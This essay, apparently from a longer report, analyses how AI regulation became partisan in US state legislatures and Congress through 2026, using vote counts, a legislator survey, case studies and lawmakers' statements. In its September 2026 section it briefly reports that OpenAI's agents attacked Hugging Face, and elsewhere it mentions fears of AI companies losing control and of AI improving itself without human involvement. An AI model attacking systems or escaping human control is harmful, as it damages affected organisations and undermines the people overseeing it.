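The Ratepayer Protection Act shows how lopsided and party-line votes can both hide what members think. The bill is meant to stop households from paying for the power lines and other equipment that data centres need. It would require state utility regulators to consider making large users pay those costs, but the regulators could decide not to.

In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass a measure on electricity bills. Members who wanted strict rules could support it as a first step, and those who disliked regulation could support it because it didn't require companies to do anything. The vote shows that almost no member wanted to oppose lower electricity bills shortly before an election, but not how many would have made the companies pay.

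The Senate voted on the bill on 30 September, and only 4 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus (8.5 per cent) supported it. At least 98 per cent of House Democrats had supported the same bill within the previous month. House and Senate Democrats surely don't disagree about data centres by 90 percentage points, so the House vote probably didn't measure what Democrats thought.

The timing explains much of the difference. The bill's Senate sponsor, Jon Husted, was a Republican in a close race in Ohio, and his opponent called him the "face of data centers" in advertisements. Republicans gave his bill one of their last votes before the campaign, according to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Democrats knew that passing it could help him keep his seat. Chuck Schumer, their leader, called the bill a fraud because it was optional.

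The Democrats' alternative, from Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, would make large electricity users pay for the upgrades they need. Husted had tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent earlier in September, but Heinrich proposed his version instead, and Ohio's other senator objected to Heinrich's. The parties disagreed about whether the rule should be compulsory, but the Senate never held a recorded vote on Heinrich's bill to show how many members of each party agreed with him.

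## Case studies of how AI positions become partisan

In September 2026, almost every House Democrat voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act and almost every Senate Democrat voted to block it. Vote totals can't explain a reversal like that. Case studies are more likely to, because they follow an issue through hearings, drafts and arguments. The most detailed case studies on AI cover state legislatures, which were regulating it while Congress was still mostly holding hearings.

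### Four triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, start from the premise that parties have no positions on a new issue, and that voters and lobbyists haven't yet told politicians which side to take. Each of four things can then make the issue partisan or keep the parties together.

| Trigger | Tends to unite the parties | Tends to divide them |
|---|---|---|
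| How people define the problem | A new problem, such as secret algorithms | An old quarrel, such as racial bias |
| Which policy tools they propose | Notice, consent, disclosure | Strict rules, larger agencies |
| Who takes part | Academics; industries that AI threatens | Business groups facing civil rights groups |
| Which policy field they attach it to | The government's own use of technology | Insurance, policing |

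Established policy fields, such as policing and education, have their own committees, lobbyists and habitual disagreements. AI affects many of these fields, so advocates can often choose which one a bill falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A sponsor who wants to limit facial recognition could present the bill as a policing measure, which would draw it into decades-old arguments about crime, or could also cover schools and perhaps avoid some of those arguments.

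They also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat might vote for a weak rule as a first step towards a strong one, while a Republican might vote for it to make a strong one less likely. Both would be satisfied with the weak rule until somebody proposed the stronger one.

### The survey of state legislators

In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Some of the results by party follow.

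| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automated recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: replacing human labour | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
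| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Republicans and Democrats reported similar levels of concern about AI but disagreed about how government should respond. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own expertise in AI. When asked whom to listen to, they ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But both parties on average ranked academics second on ethical and social questions.

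The large gaps are more informative than the small ones. The sample's proportions imply about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a party gap is around 17 points if all of them answered. The true gap on police use could be anywhere from 16 to 50 points. On social and ethical risks, it could be anywhere from a Democratic lead of more than 20 points to a Republican lead of about 10. So the survey shows that the parties disagreed about remedies, but it can't establish that they agreed about risks.

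The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all state legislators. Analysing each party separately mostly corrects for this, but it doesn't help if the few Republicans who reply to an email about AI policy are the ones most interested in regulating it.

### Four laws in three states

Jacobson and colleagues then traced four laws through their hearings and votes.

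A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original version would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed whether there was any racial bias to fix, and the bill narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

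The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release more defendants without bail, unexpectedly supported the bill, and its trade association helped draft it. The survey found that Republicans listen to business, and in this case an established industry wanted regulation.

Illinois passed a law in 2019 that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment included no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

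Colorado's two laws fit the account less easily. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing for discrimination. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or sought major changes, while twelve consumer, civil rights and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans were divided.

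The 2022 law was stricter, so its policy tool should have made it more partisan. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the milder reaction to the witnesses and to the combination of policing with education. They may be right, but the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy field all changed between the two bills, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. With four triggers and four cases, the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. It would be stronger if it predicted which trigger has more effect when two conflict.

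The choice of cases also overstates bipartisanship, because all four bills became law and a bill killed by party conflict could not have been selected.

### A larger sample of state bills

Chinnu Parinandi and his colleagues studied more bills in less detail. Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center's podcast that they had found 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and matched them to roll-call votes. Human readers classed a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public or preserving equal opportunity. That would include a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names, but not a commission to attract data centres.

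Democrats were more likely to favour the consumer-protection bills. Support for the other bills, mostly about economic development, showed no clear party trend. This fits the Colorado insurance case, and it means the share of a legislature's AI votes that look partisan depends on how many of its AI bills protect consumers.

Evidence from before 2023 can suggest how AI becomes partisan in Congress but not how partisan it is now. The survey and the bills nearly all predate ChatGPT, and none of the four laws concerned AI killing large numbers of people or escaping control. Parinandi said that legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem. Colorado's Democratic majority could pass its insurance bill without any Republican votes. Sponsors in the US Senate usually need votes from the other party, so they have more reason to avoid a party fight. The state cases also don't show what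 happens when a president takes a side.

If Congress resembles the states, concern about AI catastrophe should cross party lines more easily than support for any particular law to prevent it.

### From the 2024 task force to the May 2026 letter

House leaders set up a task force on AI in 2024 with 12 members from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It made 89 recommendations by the end of the year. The task force was bipartisan by design and its report was not binding, so members risked little by agreeing. Jacobson and colleagues excluded task forces from their cases because the political stakes were too low. In an article republished by Hindustan Times, The Wall Street Journal wrote that earlier working groups had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. However, the task force's two leaders later wrote the FRONTIER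 Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, each with a partner from the other party.

Soon after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration was now avoiding the word "safety", which gave Republicans a reason to describe the same fears in other language.

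In May 2026, 35 House members signed a letter about AI cyber threats to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had discovered thousands of serious software flaws, more than 99 per cent of them still unrepaired. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported 32 signers, but the final version from Representative Latta's office (2026) has 35. The letter doesn't list the signers' parties, but 19 are Republicans and 16 are Democrats. Based on a later count of House members, that is 8.7 per cent of Republicans and 7.5 per cent of Democrats, a gap of about 1 point.

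Besides software flaws, the letter asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with building more capable AI. It also asked for plans in case someone stole a dangerous model. Concern about mass-casualty weapons counts as a catastrophic-risk position, though the letter did not discuss AI acting against human wishes.

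Only one of the 19 Republican signers, Nathaniel Moran, is on Roe's list of members who took AGI seriously, compared with four of the 16 Democrats. A scorer looking for talk of AGI or danger "to humanity" could easily miss the other 18 Republicans. A signature covers the whole letter, so some of them may have signed only because of the cybersecurity requests.

All four triggers made the letter to the National Cyber Director unlikely to start a party fight. The problem was new, the field was cybersecurity, the beneficiaries included software companies, and its main requests were for plans, monitoring and voluntary arrangements. The two leaders could therefore each argue for it in their own way. In *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, published by Representative Latta's office, Latta warned about China and other "bad actors", while Matsui talked about hospitals,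 banks, utilities and schools.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the administration on the same day. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), from his office, shows him commending officials for handling the new security threats and linking those threats to competition with China. In May 2026, a Republican could evidently ask a Republican president for AI oversight if the request was about national security and came with praise.

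### September 2026, speaker by speaker

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Members of Congress then had to respond in public, about seven weeks before an election.

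The table lists separately what nine of them said about the danger and what they wanted done. It draws on Hindustan Times, Solender, Ya Libnan, Gold, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

| Member | On the danger | On the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thune (R), Senate majority leader | Some AI threats are "more consequential" | Guardrails that keep the US ahead |
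| Cruz (R) | "This is scary stuff" | A bill on biological and nuclear threats |
| Hawley (R) | Recent attacks "removed lingering doubts" about AI agents | A vote on his federal testing bill |
| Luna (R) | Urgent enough to recall Congress | A special session on AI |
| Johnson (R), Speaker of the House | Lawmakers should not panic; losing to China is the threat | Talks with AI executives, no emergency session |
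| Schumer (D), Senate minority leader | Warning bells louder than ever | A classified briefing; Congress to act if Trump doesn't |
| Jeffries (D), House minority leader | Lawmakers must "act urgently" | AI as a party priority, few details |
| Sanders (I) | Companies are losing control of their technology | A ban on superintelligence and a pause |
| Khanna (D) | Harms need urgent attention | Certification, criminal penalties, a new agency |

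Eight of the nine treated advanced AI as a danger that Congress should address. Johnson was the exception, so four of the five Republicans and all four members on the Democratic side held this view, a gap of 20 percentage points. That gap is based on only nine people whom reporters chose to quote, so it is weak evidence about the other 526 members of Congress.

Views on remedies crossed party lines. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on the same bill, while Sanders and Khanna wanted something much stricter than Klobuchar did. Luna wanted Congress to return, but Johnson, her own party's Speaker, did not. Hawley wanted mandatory federal testing, and later that month said he didn't know whether AI was an existential threat. He and Sanders agreed more on the need to restrain AI companies than on whether AI was an existential threat.

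The parties did differ on whether to criticise the administration. Schumer accused it of ignoring the danger, and no Republican in the table did. With an election coming, Democrats had reason to blame the president for inaction, while Republicans who wanted a law had to ask for it without faulting him.

Most of these members took their positions before Coxon resigned. Hawley's bill was almost a year old, John Thune had said in July that he had long been working on the Senate bill, and Sanders announced his ban on 3 September. Many more members joined the argument in September, but opponents of new rules also had a reason to speak up, so both concern and resistance became easier to see. Simply comparing statements from August and September would therefore fail to separate members who had changed their minds from those who had not been asked before.

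### The triggers at work

In their talks, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar defined the problem narrowly. Cruz described the bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, which members of both parties already feared. Sanders defined the problem more broadly, arguing that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not control the future. That ties AI to his long-standing argument about wealth and power, which probably attracts progressives and puts off most Republicans, though not all conservatives. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had both turned against data centres.

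The senators had more trouble agreeing on regulatory tools. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies appeal to a federal court. The same day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. This resembles the Illinois case, where agreement on a mild rule broke down when a tougher one was proposed.

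The talks may have stopped for reasons other than party. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a report by Punchbowl, wrote that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September there was also little chance of action before the election.

Arguments about the people involved looked more openly partisan. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the push for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said that the decision to leave was his own. The dispute matters because Jacobson and colleagues found that experts could keep the parties in agreement in the states,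 and they can only do that if both parties regard them as experts. A Republican who sees Coxon as a Democratic activist has a reason to discount his warning without examining it.

Cruz shows how the two reactions can coexist. He called AI frightening on television, worked on a bill with a Democrat, and spread doubts about the man whose warning had helped create the alarm. A database that recorded only one of these actions would misrepresent his position.

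Responsibility for AI is also scattered across committees that deal with security, jobs, energy and consumers. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked Jeffries for a select committee on AI. It is unclear whether that would reduce partisanship, because a new committee would avoid some old disputes but might be made up of the members with the firmest views.

### The president and his party

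On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post that day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. These were probably the most partisan disputes anyone could have linked to AI risk, because the comparison made concern about AI look like disloyalty to him.

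The president's earlier positions had been milder. He had said he favoured kill switches. An order of 2 June directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with the makers of the most advanced models, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), and in August the government introduced a voluntary security review. A Republican who supported safety testing in July could reasonably have thought the president did too.

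The timing of Republicans' statements is a rough test of Trump's influence. Johnson warned against emergency legislation on 13 September, a day before the posts, so they can't explain his position, although he and Trump had discussed AI. Thune defended guardrails on the day of the posts. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill the next day, and John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his kill-switch bill the day after that. The posts did not silence these senators, though they may have silenced others.

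Republicans had also resisted the White House in 2025, over the moratorium on state AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2025) counted Rand Paul among the moratorium's most determined Republican opponents. Those opponents could appeal to states' rights and child safety, which Republican voters already valued. Opposing Trump on catastrophic risk is harder because there is no equally familiar conservative argument for doing so. Paul fought the moratorium and then blocked Kennedy's bill, and was sceptical of government power both times.

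Trump could also unite the party behind a law. Semafor quoted one observer who thought a framework from Congress could pass if Trump endorsed it and overcame the opposition of people like Bannon. That is a guess, but it's plausible, because a Republican who privately wants testing would find it much easier to vote for once the president had asked for it.

The president can refuse to sign a bill even if he influences no one in Congress. On the day of the posts, he suggested that existing powers were enough, which Reuters interpreted to mean that he would not sign new rules. Senators have less reason to cast a difficult vote for a bill that will probably never become law, so a veto threat can reduce visible Republican support without changing any Republican's opinion.

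### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined fears about technology with complaints about electricity bills, so it doesn't show how many people voted because of catastrophic risk.

Both parties still seem interested in regulating AI after the election. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times report, describes a growing will to regulate among Democrats and Republicans after years of deadlock. The proposals it lists include independent monitoring of AI systems and a ban on AI that improves itself without human involvement.

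The proposals became stricter, mainly because Democrats were writing more of them. Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not accepted by December, is the clearest sign of strain. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that preemption will become far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum. That would remove a concession that Republicans might have accepted in exchange for safety rules.

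Democrats also disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and taxes on AI, according to the National Law Review. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a joint committee.

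The president's position had not visibly changed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would require 11 of the 44 Republican senators and, if all 435 House members voted, 31 House Republicans in addition to the 259 Democrats. Nineteen House Republicans signed the May letter, which asked mainly for plans and voluntary arrangements.
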